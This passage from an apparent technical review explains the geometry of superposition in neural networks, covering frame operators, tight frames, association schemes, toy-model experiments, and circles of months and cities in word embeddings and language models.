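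The converse also holds. If each feature lies in a single eigenspace, each Dᵢ equals that feature's leverage and the total is the rank. Saturation and localization are therefore equivalent, but the theorem does not explain why a trained network would satisfy either condition. Ivanov and colleagues rely instead on experiments, in which the total came close to m across 3,200 training runs of the toy model.

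As a corollary, a localized feature has Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖²/λ. Researchers can check this by plotting Dᵢ against squared length, where all the localized features in an eigenspace should fall on a line through the origin with slope 1/λ.

### When saturation is only approximate

Trained networks come close to saturation but don't reach it, so Ivanov and colleagues also work out what a small shortfall implies. If σᵢ = 1 − Dᵢ/ℓᵢ is the fraction of its leverage that feature i wastes, then the total shortfall, the rank minus the sum of the Dᵢ, is exactly Σᵢ ℓᵢσᵢ. When the shortfall is 2 per cent of the rank, features that waste at least 20 per cent of their leverage can hold at most a tenth of the total leverage, so badly delocalized features can exist but can't take up much of the space.

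A second bound concerns a feature whose eigenvalues all lie in a band from λ⁻ to λ⁺:

σᵢ ≤ ((λ⁺ − λ⁻) / (λ⁺ + λ⁻))²

A feature spread over eigenvalues up to 10 per cent above and below a midpoint falls at most 1 per cent short of saturation. The theory therefore needs only approximate localization to explain near-saturation. For the same reason, near-saturation is a weak test of localization, since a moderately spread feature can also pass it.

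The sum of the Dᵢ is a blunt test of structure, because even random directions come close to the maximum when there are many features per dimension. With 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, each Dᵢ is about 1/17, so they add up to about 3,855, or 94 per cent of the maximum. The total is this high even though the eigenvalues of the frame operator range from about 9 to 25. In general, n random directions of equal length in m dimensions reach about n/(n + m) of the maximum, m. A total well above the random figure, or features that fall on a few distinct straight lines, would be stronger evidence of structure.

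### Eigenspaces contain tight frames

When each feature lies in a single eigenspace, the features fall into clusters, one for each distinct eigenvalue. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular when their eigenvalues differ, so features in different clusters do not interfere.

The features within a cluster form a tight frame. For any vector v in the eigenspace with eigenvalue λ, Fv = λv. Fv is also the sum of wⱼ⟨wⱼ, v⟩ over all features, and the features outside the cluster contribute nothing because they are perpendicular to v. The terms from the cluster's own features therefore sum to λv. Since this holds for every v in the eigenspace, the cluster's frame operator is λ times the identity there.

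If a cluster has p features of length 1 in d dimensions, the eigenvalues add up to p, so λ = p/d and every Dᵢ is d/p. This gives 3/4 for a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions) and 3/8 for a square antiprism (eight features in three dimensions). It also gives the values for triangles, opposite pairs and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues found all of these shapes in their toy models.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, describe the result in terms of frame theory, the mathematics of overcomplete sets of vectors: fractional dimensionality is optimal when W is a "tegum product" of tight frames, which combines tight frames in perpendicular subspaces. They also point to an earlier version of the idea by Scherlis and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that tight frames are optimal for their measure of capacity in a network with quadratic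 activations.

However, a tight frame can have many shapes. Twisting the top face of a cube by 45 degrees in its own plane produces a square antiprism. The twist does not change the square's frame operator, so the cube and the antiprism have the same F, 8/3 times the identity, and the same Dᵢ of 3/8. Ivanov and colleagues mention this pair and note that only a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or their equivalent in other dimensions) is determined by being a tight frame.

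In a tight frame of d + 1 unit vectors in d dimensions, every pair has an inner product of 1/d in absolute value, but the signs can vary. For example, if the scissors vector is reversed while rock and paper stay the same, the frame operator doesn't change, but the three vectors no longer form an equilateral triangle.

### Identifying the shape with association schemes

Ivanov and colleagues use association schemes to tell shapes apart. Mathematicians developed these schemes to describe regular patterns of relations. A scheme sorts all the pairs of objects in a set into a few kinds of relation. In a pentagon, for example, two corners can be the same, neighbours or non-neighbours. The sorting must be regular, meaning that the number of objects related in given ways to both members of a pair depends only on how those two members are related to each other. In the pentagon, two neighbouring corners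 never have a neighbour in common, and two non-neighbouring corners always have exactly one.

Each relation can be written as a table with a 1 for every pair in that relation and a 0 for every other pair. Because the counts are regular, all the tables of a scheme share the same eigenspaces, called strata. The objects here are features, so each vector in a stratum gives one weight to each feature. The pentagon has three strata: weights that are all equal, weights that rise and fall once around the pentagon, and weights that rise and fall twice.

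The identification theorem applies to the local Gram matrix, the part of G that belongs to one cluster. If the entries of this matrix depend only on the relation between the two features, the matrix is a weighted sum of the relation tables, so it multiplies every vector in a given stratum by the same number. Conversely, the projection onto each stratum is a weighted sum of the tables, so a Gram matrix that multiplies each stratum by a single number is also such a sum, and its entries depend only on the relation. A cluster is therefore an instance of a scheme exactly when its Gram matrix multiplies each stratum by a single number.

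A simplex has the simplest scheme, in which two features are either the same or different. Its two strata are the weight vectors whose entries are all equal and those whose entries add up to zero. For p features, the local Gram matrix multiplies the first kind by 0, because the feature vectors cancel when weighted equally, and the second kind by p/(p − 1). This factor is 3/2 for the hand game (p = 3) and 2 for the coin (p = 2). Rock, paper and the reverse of scissors do not fit this pattern, because their vectors do not cancel when weighted equally.

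In the main text, Ivanov and colleagues say that the eigenspaces of the Gram matrix must coincide with the strata. Taken literally, this is possible only for a simplex or a set of identical vectors. The eigenvalues of a tight frame's Gram matrix can only be λ and 0, so it has at most two eigenspaces, and most schemes have more strata than that. In the pentagon, the stratum of weights that rise and fall once has eigenvalue 5/2, and the other two strata share the eigenvalue 0. The proof uses the version in the appendix, which requires only that each stratum lie within one eigenspace.

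The list of eigenvalues therefore cannot identify a shape. For a cube and a square antiprism it is the same, 8/3 three times and 0 five times, and the difference lies in the eigenspaces of the local Gram matrix. Those eigenspaces and eigenvalues together contain exactly what the local Gram matrix contains, so one can simply look at its entries:

| Shape | Inner products of one corner with the other seven |
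|---|---|
| Cube | 0.33 (three), −0.33 (three), −1 (one) |
| Square antiprism | 0.33 (two), 0.14 (two), −0.33 (one), −0.80 (two) |

The scheme alone does not always determine the shape. If one lists the corners of a square antiprism alternately from the top and the bottom, the relations between them follow the same pattern as those in a regular octagon. The two shapes therefore have the same scheme, but they differ in which strata have a nonzero eigenvalue.

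### Whether training preserves a symmetric arrangement

The theorems so far describe a set of features at one moment. Ivanov and colleagues also ask why training should arrive at tight frames and stay there. For the toy model, in the idealized case where training takes infinitely small steps, they derive

dG/dt = −(GΦ + ΦG)

where Φ is a symmetric table built from the inputs and the reconstruction errors. Two things can happen to the spectrum as a result: the eigenvalues drift, and features transfer some of their length from one eigenspace to another. The transfer stops when Φ commutes with the projections onto the eigenspaces, meaning that the order in which one applies them makes no difference.

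Symmetric arrangements meet this condition if all features are equally frequent and equally important. Nothing then distinguishes one corner of the shape from another, so Φ has the same symmetry as the arrangement and belongs to the same association scheme, whose matrices all commute. Training may lengthen or shorten the vectors, but it does not break the symmetry.

Being at a fixed point does not show that the arrangement would survive a small disturbance, and Ivanov and colleagues offer its stability only as a hypothesis. Their condition also seems incomplete, because the cube is fully symmetric and satisfies it as well as the antiprism does, yet the antiprism is the shape that appears in trained toy models. The signs of the overlaps may explain the difference. If one feature is active at strength 1 and there is no bias, the ReLU removes the negative interference, and the squares of the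 remaining interference add up to 0.33 for the cube and 0.26 for the antiprism.

### What the frame operator loses about signs

The preference for the antiprism could not have come from F, because F is the same for both shapes. F leaves out much more than the numbering of the features. Two sets of n vectors have the same frame operator exactly when W′ = WQ for some n × n matrix Q that preserves lengths. Some of these matrices only renumber the features or reverse their signs, but most mix the features together.

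Reversing the sign of a vector w leaves F unchanged because (−w)(−w)ᵀ = wwᵀ. In one dimension, the opposite pair w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and the duplicates w₁ = w₂ = 1 both have F = 2 and Dᵢ = 1/2 for each feature. A ReLU decoder can tell the opposite pair apart by the sign of the activation, but it cannot tell the duplicates apart because either feature produces an activation of 1.

If each feature is present on 5 per cent of inputs, as in Shi and colleagues' example, the duplicates have an expected squared error of 0.0475 even with the best possible decoder, barely less than the 0.05 from leaving one feature out. The opposite pair has an expected squared error of 0.005.

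Ivanitskiy and colleagues provide an exact criterion that makes the role of signs clear. They consider features that are either present at strength 1 or absent, and ask for the largest k such that, with suitable biases, the toy model's output is positive for exactly the features that are present whenever at most k of them are. For every feature i, two quantities must add up to less than ‖wᵢ‖²:

- the sum of its k largest positive overlaps, which is the worst false reading when feature i is absent;
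- the sum of the sizes of its k − 1 largest negative overlaps, which is the most that other features can subtract from its reading when it is present.

For rock, paper and scissors, the criterion gives k = 2, but reversing rock lowers this to k = 1. Paper and scissors sum to the reverse of rock, so after the reversal, an input with paper and scissors produces the same activation vector as an input with reversed rock alone. The reversal does not change F, any of the Dᵢ or any of the absolute cosines.

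Signs have only a limited effect on this criterion, though. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a version of k computed from absolute overlaps alone is never smaller than the true value and is at most about twice as large. They also study equiangular tight frames, whose cosines all have the same absolute value. They prove that if such a frame has at least two more features than dimensions, k depends only on n and m, so reversing any number of signs does not change it. Among these frames, signs matter only for simplices, which are also some of the shapes that small networks form most readily.

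### What the frame operator loses about grouping

F can also fail to show which features belong together. Take two equilateral triangles in perpendicular planes of a four-dimensional space. The frame operator of each triangle is 1.5 times the identity on its own plane, so for all six features F = 1.5·I, which is the same in every direction and doesn't separate the two triangles. Every Dᵢ is 2/3, and they sum to 4.

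Now take six vectors of length 1 with the inner products

⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ = −½ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) for i ≠ j

where the angles θ are 0°, 30°, 60°, 90°, 120° and 150°. Their Gram matrix is 1.5 times the identity minus half the table of all the cosines cos(θᵢ − θⱼ), including the ones on the diagonal. That table is the Gram matrix of six directions in a plane, 30 degrees apart, and its eigenvalues are 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The eigenvalues of the new Gram matrix are therefore 0 twice and 1.5 four times. So these six vectors also fill four dimensions, with F = 1.5·I and every Dᵢ equal to 2/3.

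In the pair of triangles, each feature overlaps with two others and is perpendicular to the remaining three, so the set divides into two groups that never interfere with each other. In the other arrangement, each feature overlaps with four others and is perpendicular to only one, and the set cannot be divided into perpendicular groups.

The difference would matter in practice. By Ivanitskiy and colleagues' criterion, the two triangles support any two active features, while the other arrangement supports only one. In that arrangement, the readout for the feature at 0° is 0.68 when it is absent and the features at 120° and 150° are both active, but only 0.57 when it is active together with the feature at 30°, so no bias can separate the feature's presence from its absence.

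One arrangement can be turned gradually into the other. The same formula gives the two triangles when the angles are 0°, 0°, 0°, 90°, 90° and 90°. If each 0° angle is paired with a 90° angle, the angles of one pair can be increased together to 30° and 120°, and those of another to 60° and 150°, which gives the undivided arrangement. F and every Dᵢ stay constant throughout, so the frame operator cannot be used to distinguish these two arrangements or any of the continuous range between them.

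The Gram matrix distinguishes the two triangles from the undivided set. For the two triangles, linking every pair of features with a nonzero inner product produces two separate groups of three. The undivided set fits no association scheme, because a scheme requires every feature to have the same list of inner products with the others, and here the feature at 0° has one inner product of −0.43 while the feature at 30° has two. A saturated network could therefore contain clusters that the identification theorem does not cover.

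Ivanov and colleagues compare pairwise analysis to knowing the distances between cities, and global analysis to having a map. But a complete table of distances is enough to draw the map, just as the complete Gram matrix is enough to reconstruct the features. F alone is not enough to reconstruct them, so the identification theorem also uses the part of the Gram matrix that belongs to one cluster. If 10,000 features fall into clusters of five, these local Gram matrices have 50,000 entries in total, compared with 100 million in the full matrix G.

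### What the largest eigenvalue guarantees

The criterion for k covers the worst possible combination of active features. If features are active at random, the spectrum gives a guarantee that is harder to see from the list of overlaps. Ivanitskiy and colleagues suppose that each feature is independently present with probability p. The variance of the interference on feature i is then at most p wᵢᵀFwᵢ, which is at most pλ‖wᵢ‖², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of F. So λ limits the typical noise on every readout at once.

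They combine this with the mutual coherence μ, which limits how much any single feature can contribute. For vectors of length 1, the toy model with suitable biases detects every feature correctly with probability at least 1 − ε if

p ≤ (1/λmax) × (1/(8 log(2n/ε)) − μ/6)

A tight frame has λmax = n/m, the smallest possible value for its number of features. If its coherence is also low, on the order of m/log n features can be active at once. For equiangular tight frames, only about √m active features are safe in the worst case.

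The bound is conservative. For the 65,536 random directions, whose largest cosine is about 0.1, the bracket is negative for every ε, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Yet a simple threshold works well on those directions when about 50 features are active. The guarantee also requires pairwise information, both for μ, which is the largest single overlap, and for the biases, which depend on the sum of each feature's signed overlaps.

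### From toy models to trained networks

Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their theory. Identifying the geometry fully requires capacity saturation, which they have verified only in toy models. The spectral measure describes interference completely only if features are localized, and nobody has yet measured whether they are in large models. The equation for dG/dt is simple because the toy model uses the same matrix to store and read features, so the loss depends on the weights only through G and the biases. Most layers of a language model do not have this property.

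Ivanov and colleagues expect localization in larger networks by analogy with the physics of disordered materials. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney found that the weight matrices of trained networks tend to have heavy-tailed spectra, with a few eigenvalues much larger than the rest. In disordered materials, such spectra go together with eigenvectors concentrated on a few coordinates. This is indirect evidence for localization in networks, and the spectral measure would allow a direct test.

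Such a test would need a rule for when two eigenvalues count as equal. The theorems concern eigenvalues that are exactly equal, as symmetry makes them in an ideal toy model. A matrix estimated from a real network will almost always have m different eigenvalues, each with a one-dimensional eigenspace. Exact localization would then require every feature to lie along one of m perpendicular directions, which would rule out structures such as triangles and pentagons. Researchers would have to group nearby eigenvalues together, and the clusters they found could depend on the tolerance they chose.

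The theorems make no assumption about which features occur together. But the experiments that support saturation use idealized data with sparse, independent features, and Prieto and colleagues argue that the resulting picture of regular polytopes is incomplete for realistic data. F and G also contain no information about what the features mean, so the theory can locate a shared subspace, but we need evidence from outside the weights to decide whether the sharing is structural or incidental.

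The formulas apply to any matrix, but they describe feature geometry only if the columns are features. In a language model, the obvious substitute for the features is the dictionary of an SAE. Its frame operator depends on the choices made in building the dictionary as well as on the network. If a larger SAE replaces one decoder direction with ten nearly parallel ones of the same length, that direction's contribution to F becomes about ten times as large, although the network has not changed.

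## Experiments on small networks whose features are known

The frame operator of an SAE dictionary depends partly on how the dictionary was built. Small networks avoid this problem because researchers choose the features and can read each feature's direction from its column of W. They can also change one property of the data at a time, such as how often features occur or which ones occur together, and see how the arrangement of features changes.

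### Independent features

Elhage and colleagues trained the toy model, with m = 30 dimensions, on 400 independent features of equal importance and sparsity. They repeated this over a range of sparsities and estimated the number of dimensions per feature as m/‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of all the squared weights. This sum is roughly the number of features represented, because a feature's squared length is near 1 if the network represents it and near 0 if it doesn't.

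The number of dimensions per feature stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities, rather than falling smoothly as the features became sparser. In this range, the network had put the features into opposite pairs, with two features to each dimension. The fractional dimensionalities of single features clustered at 1/2 (an opposite pair), and also at 3/4 (a tetrahedron), 2/3 (a triangle), 2/5 (a pentagon) and 3/8 (a square antiprism).

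Much of this is explained by inputs with only one active feature, which make up most non-empty inputs when features are very sparse. If every represented feature has length 1 and the biases are zero, the loss on such an input is the sum of the squares of the positive overlaps, the quantity that was smaller for the antiprism than for the cube. Training then has to spread points over a sphere as if they repelled each other. This resembles the Thomson problem of finding how electrons would settle on a sphere. For eight electrons, the solution is a square antiprism.

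For five electrons, the answer is a triangular bipyramid, the shape of the hand-game and coin example. Its five corners share three dimensions, an average of 3/5 of a dimension each. Elhage and colleagues found features at 2/3 and 1/2, the values for the triangle and the opposite pair that make up the bipyramid, but no group of features at 3/5. They suggest that the network benefits from keeping such parts in perpendicular subspaces because this limits how many features can interfere with one readout.

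The shapes distort when the features differ. With five features in a plane, each active on 5 per cent of inputs, the network arranges them in a regular pentagon. If one feature becomes more frequent, the others move away from it, and if it becomes rarer, they move closer to it. Below a certain frequency, the network abruptly stops representing the rare feature and arranges the other four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

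Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model, because it seemed "too elegant to be true".

### A sweep of 3,200 networks

Ivanov and colleagues covered many more settings to test whether the fractional dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions, the condition their localization theorem requires. They trained toy models with 1,024 equally important features at 32 widths, from 16 to 512 dimensions, and 50 sparsities, from 0 to 0.99, with two random seeds for each combination. This gave 3,200 networks and 3,276,800 feature vectors.

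The totals were close to m in all the runs, but slightly below it when the features were very sparse. The shortfall came from features that were spread over several eigenspaces, not from unused dimensions, since W kept its full rank.

How much this shows depends on the network's width. With 1,024 features, random directions of equal length would reach about 98 per cent of the maximum total in 16 dimensions, but only about 67 per cent in 512. A total close to the maximum is therefore evidence of structure in the widest networks, but little evidence in the narrowest, where random directions would almost guarantee it.

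Dense features can also give a high total without forming triangles or opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues note that when equally important features are always active, the network uses arbitrary directions. If it keeps an arbitrary m-dimensional part of the input, as a network without a ReLU would, the frame operator is the identity. Every feature then lies in the operator's only eigenspace, and the total is exactly m.

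Ivanov and colleagues also checked whether features formed straight lines in a plot of Dᵢ against squared length, as localized features should. For each cluster, they compared the quality of this fit with the largest share each feature had in any one eigenspace, averaged over the features. The fit depended strongly on sparsity. Denser features interfered more and settled into tighter configurations, while sparser features were more spread out over the spectrum. They report the same linear relation for networks whose features differ in sparsity.

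This trend matters for language models, whose features may be much sparser than any in the sweep. At a sparsity of 0.99, each feature is active on one input in 100, and about ten of the 1,024 are active at once. In the earlier example with 65,536 features, 50 of them active at a time, each is active on only about one input in 1,300. The sweep's results get less tidy as features get sparser.

Ivanov and colleagues attribute the deviation to a minority of spread-out features that take up little of the space. Their bound for near-saturation supports this, but it limits the total leverage of such features, not their number. A network could represent many rare features weakly, with short vectors, and most of them could be spread over several eigenspaces without lowering the total much.

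### Features that occur together

Everything so far concerns features that occur independently, but features in text do not. Elhage and colleagues began to study dependent features by linking them in two ways. In a correlated set, all the features were active or inactive together, although their strengths varied independently. In an anticorrelated set, only one feature could be active at a time.

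When the networks had enough dimensions, they represented correlated features in perpendicular directions. With fewer dimensions, they used similar directions, so the interference between the features was positive. With fewer still, they merged the features into one direction. Anticorrelated features tended to end up in opposite directions.

The merging follows principal component analysis (PCA), a standard compression method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most. For two features a and b that always occur together, the direction of greatest variation, or first principal component, is (a + b)/√2. A network with room for only one direction keeps it and discards the difference between a and b. In a test with three correlated pairs in a plane, sparse features formed a hexagon with partners next to each other. As the features became less sparse, the partners moved closer together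 until the network behaved like PCA.

Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition are partly complementary strategies. But these experiments produced no arrangement like the months of the year in calendar order. The features came in separate groups, so compression could only make the members of a group indistinguishable. In text, by contrast, each word is correlated with many others to different degrees.

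### Training on word occurrences

Prieto and colleagues kept the toy model but replaced its artificial inputs with text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding function words such as prepositions. Each input is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that shows which of these words appear in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained on 1.6 million such blocks and kept 180,000 for validation.

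The features are the words, so the researchers still know what they are, but the correlations between them come from real text. For example, January occurs more often with February and December than with August.

#### Why interference can help

Prieto and colleagues start from a network without a ReLU. Let each xᵢ now stand for a feature's deviation from its average, since the bias can supply the average itself. The Gram matrix G = WᵀW of the best such network is the projection P onto the first m principal components of the data. As before, the reconstruction of feature i is the signal ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ plus the interference from all the other features, written Iᵢ here. If εᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the reconstruction error, then

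Iᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ − εᵢ

If the covariance matrix of the features has rank at most m, all the variation in the data fits into m dimensions. The projection then loses nothing, so εᵢ is zero and Iᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ. The interference is proportional to the signal, and adding it to the feature's own contribution, ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ, gives exactly xᵢ.

The smallest example has one dimension and two features that are always present together at equal strength. The best directions are w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2. When both features have strength 1, each contributes 1/2 to its own readout and 1/2 to the other's, so both readouts are correct. Both readouts would be wrong if only one feature were present.

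The arrangement also keeps the sum of the squared weights small. This sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries of G, which is m for a projection onto m dimensions. In a network that treats interference as noise, each feature must produce its whole readout alone, so its vector needs a length near 1. The squared weights of such a network therefore add up to about n if it represents all n features. In the two-feature example, the total is 1 for the projection and 2 for the network that treats interference as noise. Weight decay, which is common in training, penalizes large squared weights, so it favours the solution that relies on correlations.

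The covariance of real text is only approximately low rank, and the remaining error can produce false readings of absent words. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove these false readings, so a network can benefit from constructive interference while filtering out harmful interference.

This derivation exposes a blind spot in the frame operator. All the nonzero eigenvalues of a projection are 1, and F has the same nonzero eigenvalues as G, so F is the identity. Each Dᵢ equals ‖wᵢ‖², and they add up to exactly m. A linear network that arranges its features entirely by their correlations therefore satisfies the saturation condition perfectly, and F contains no trace of the arrangement, which is all in G. (Weight decay would lower the eigenvalues of F a little, and more for components with less variance, so F would then show something.)

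#### The same correlations, different arrangements

The geometry depends on the network's width as well as on the correlations between features. Prieto and colleagues generated artificial data for 12 features, each more likely to occur with its neighbours in a cycle, and trained networks of every width on the same data. Up to five dimensions, the ReLU networks reproduced the circular pattern that PCA finds. From six to ten dimensions, they arranged the features in opposite pairs, as if the features had been independent. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and no trace of the cycle remained in the weights.

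Six dimensions are just enough for six opposite pairs. Networks with a ReLU again resembled those without one at two and three dimensions, but differed from them at larger widths, when the data varied along a figure of eight or over a sphere instead of a circle.

#### Months, Christmas and the Beatles

In a ReLU network with 1,000 dimensions trained on the Wikipedia data, the vectors for the 12 months formed a circle when projected onto their first two principal components. PCA applied directly to the occurrences of the month names gave the same circle. A linear decoder recovered the months from the activations with an R² of 0.98. No two month vectors were perpendicular. The R² shows superposition only in combination with this finding, because the decoder would have done at least as well if the vectors had been perpendicular.

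Seasonal words lined up with the months in which they tend to occur. "Christmas" lay near "December", so "December" helped reconstruct it. When all the months appeared, their contributions nearly cancelled, so they produced no false reading. Given "Christmas" alone, the network reconstructed it at only 0.2 instead of 1. On 81 per cent of the validation samples that contained "Christmas", the surrounding words brought the reconstruction closer to 1.

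"Beatles" is a more extreme example. The network reconstructed almost nothing when "Beatles" was the only word in the input, yet it explained more than half the word's variance in real text. Here too, context improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the samples containing the word. Related words, such as the surnames of the band's members, raised the readout. When they appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading. The drawback is that the network misses "Beatles" in an unrelated context.

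Such a word is difficult for any method that tests features individually. Someone who fed the network one word at a time would conclude that it did not represent "Beatles" at all.

#### How common constructive interference is

Prieto and colleagues counted a word as in linear superposition if a linear decoder could explain at least half its variance, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder could. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 words presumably missed the threshold with both decoders. This threshold is much lower than the score of 0.98 for the months, and a stricter threshold would have moved some words out of the linear group.

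Most of the words that the network could reconstruct therefore needed the ReLU. Correlations can still matter for these words. "Beatles", for example, depends on both context and the ReLU. The count groups words only by the decoder they need, so a word in the non-linear group may also benefit from constructive interference.

#### What happens as the network gets wider

With 200 dimensions, words of similar meaning formed distinct clusters on a UMAP plot. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, which fits the argument about squared weights.

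Different groups of words lost their structure at different widths. Prieto and colleagues compared the months with the first ten Roman numerals, measuring the total overlap within each group. In narrow networks, both groups were in order. At larger widths, the months became perpendicular to one another, while the numerals, which are rarer, were still in order. A single network can thus contain one group arranged by its correlations and another with no visible arrangement, depending partly on how frequent the words are.

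Words can form clear clusters even when the network represents them poorly. Words still clustered by meaning when the network explained less than 30 per cent of their variance. At 200 dimensions, science words formed subgroups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the network reconstructed many of them poorly. It placed these words along directions shared with related words but lacked the capacity to tell them apart reliably.

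When the text blocks are longer, and so contain more words at once, fewer principal components account for 95 per cent of the variance, and a linear decoder can reproduce more of the network's output. Blocks of 20 records suit constructive interference better than shorter blocks would.

The main results did not depend on training on Wikipedia, since networks trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, also had clusters and a circle of weekdays. A two-layer transformer had similar clusters and a circle of months. However, its task was to list the words that had appeared so far, which is close to the original task, rather than to predict the next word as ordinary language models do.

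### Circles without correlations

Correlations cannot explain every circle. Networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) arrange numbers in circles even when no two numbers tend to occur together. Prieto and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of feature.

A presence-coding feature records whether something, such as the word "cat", is present. A linear classifier can detect it, and different presence-coding features don't need particular positions relative to each other. They form a pattern only if they are correlated and the network has limited capacity.

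A value-coding feature represents a quantity, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle, that a linear map can recover. If a network stores the cosine and sine of an angle along two directions, its activations lie on a circle even if the angles rarely occur together. In a modular-addition network, a circle may represent 113 numbers with only two value-coding features. If those features are perpendicular, the circle is not an example of superposition.

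Prieto and colleagues trained two networks to test this. One added numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. The other took the names of two US cities and output the direction from one to the other as one of eight compass points. Each number and each of the thousand cities had a learned vector, and each pair appeared only once, so the inputs had no correlations. The second network was never given the cities' coordinates, but a linear probe trained on some of the city vectors predicted the coordinates of the other cities with an R² of 0.98.

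The researchers then changed the vectors. They either kept only the directions that carried the coordinates or the relevant sines and cosines, replacing over 90 per cent of the dimensions with their averages, or removed only those directions:

| Condition | City directions: accuracy | City directions: loss | Modular addition: accuracy | Modular addition: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.9% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.0001 |
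| Only value-coding directions kept | 93.2% | 0.29 | 94.0% | 0.16 |
| Value-coding directions removed | 22.4% | 6.39 | 3.1% | 11.75 |

The networks failed without the few value-coding directions. With only those directions, they kept most of their performance but lost about five percentage points, so the other directions still contributed something. There is no comparable experiment for the circle of months in the bag-of-words network, where calendar order could only be useful for reconstructing the input.

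Prieto and colleagues propose telling the two sources of a circle apart by checking whether the arrangement matches the pattern of co-activation. They attribute the circle of months to superposition of correlated features because it matches. They attribute the circles and maps in the other two networks to value-coding because those have no matching correlations.

The test is most useful when the correlations are absent. A match is harder to interpret, because correlated features may also carry a value that the network uses. A language model could place the months on a circle because of how they occur in text and then use the circle to work out which month comes five months after November. Prieto and colleagues suggest that a single feature may have one part that codes presence and another that codes value, and they leave separating the two in larger models to future work.

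### Symmetry in word statistics

The bag-of-words experiment shows that correlations can produce a circle, but it doesn't explain why the points are so evenly spaced or why other concepts form open curves. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive these shapes from a regularity in text. How often two months occur near each other depends mainly on the time between them, so January and March appear together about as often as June and August. The researchers call this translation symmetry because shifting both months by the same amount leaves the frequency roughly unchanged.

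They work with word embeddings of the word2vec type, which learn only from pairs of nearby words. Let qᵢⱼ be the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other, and qᵢ and qⱼ their separate frequencies. The relevant quantity for each pair is

(qᵢⱼ − qᵢqⱼ) / ½(qᵢⱼ + qᵢqⱼ)

This value is zero when two words appear together as often as chance predicts and positive when they appear together more often. An earlier result shows that these embeddings approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of the table of these values. If the embeddings have enough dimensions and the table has no negative eigenvalues, the table is the Gram matrix of the embeddings.

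#### From a symmetric table to a curve

For the months, translation symmetry means that each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves, which rise and fall a whole number of times around the year. If t is the number of the month, from 0 to 11, the embedding of that month has the coordinates

a₁cos(2πt/12), a₁sin(2πt/12), a₂cos(4πt/12), a₂sin(4πt/12), …

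up to a common factor. The size of each wave comes from the corresponding eigenvalue. If a₁ is the largest, the first two principal components show a circle. The faster waves make the curve ripple in further dimensions.

Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with time, which makes the slow waves the largest. If it fell by a factor of e every three months, the plane of the circle would contain about 56 per cent of the variance of the month vectors, and a flat plot would leave out the rest. Prieto and colleagues also saw the months ripple in a third dimension in their networks. Modell and colleagues suggested that such bending is useful to a model because it makes more functions of a value linearly readable. Karkada and colleagues' account implies that the ripples would appear even if the model never used them.

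The waves are the strata of a regular 12-sided polygon, like the patterns that rise and fall once or twice around a pentagon. The months therefore fit an association scheme, but they are far from a tight frame. In the three-month example, the frame operator of the 12 centred vectors has six different nonzero eigenvalues, and each month is spread over all six eigenspaces. The Dᵢ sum to about 5.4, although the vectors span 11 dimensions. Features can therefore be perfectly symmetric and still severely delocalized, so a search for localized features alone would miss this circle.

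Years do not wrap around, so their curve is open and its waves do not complete whole cycles. Karkada and colleagues derived the shape of this open curve and compared it with embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. The predicted curves matched well, except that the embeddings had kinks at the two world wars. The kinks appear because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that they are not interchangeable with other years.

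The waves also explain why a linear probe can recover a year from its embedding. Waves of increasing frequency can be added together to approximate a straight line, so each additional principal component makes the estimate more precise. Karkada and colleagues proved that, along a single dimension such as time, the squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components. Probes on the years 1900 to 2020 followed the predicted trend.

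#### The rest of the vocabulary

Karkada and colleagues then removed the pairwise information that seemed to produce the circle. In the table of co-occurrences, they replaced the value for each pair of months with the value expected by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order, and the inner products between months closely matched the values they had replaced.

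The information about the order of the months came from other words. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more with "August". The eigenvalue of the seasonal pattern grows with the number of words that depend on the time of year. When there are many such words, the eigenvalue is very large, and changing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects it. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

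This complicates the test that Prieto and colleagues propose. In the altered table, the circle still comes from the statistics of the text, even though no two months are correlated. A researcher who checked only the months would find no co-activation and might take the circle for value-coding. The check has to include every word that might connect the months. The modular-addition and city networks avoid this problem because their inputs contained nothing else.

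It also shows that a comparison restricted to one group of features can miss important pairs. The statistics are still pairwise, but most of the important pairs are between a month and some other word, and their effect appears only in the leading eigenvectors of the whole table.

#### How far the account extends to language models

Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with activations from Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, using short prompts that ended in a month, a year or a US state. The months formed a circle and the years an open curve, much as predicted. For the 48 contiguous states, the leading components varied slowly across the map, as they did in a model where co-occurrence depends only on distance. Embeddings from EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns whole texts into vectors, gave similar maps.

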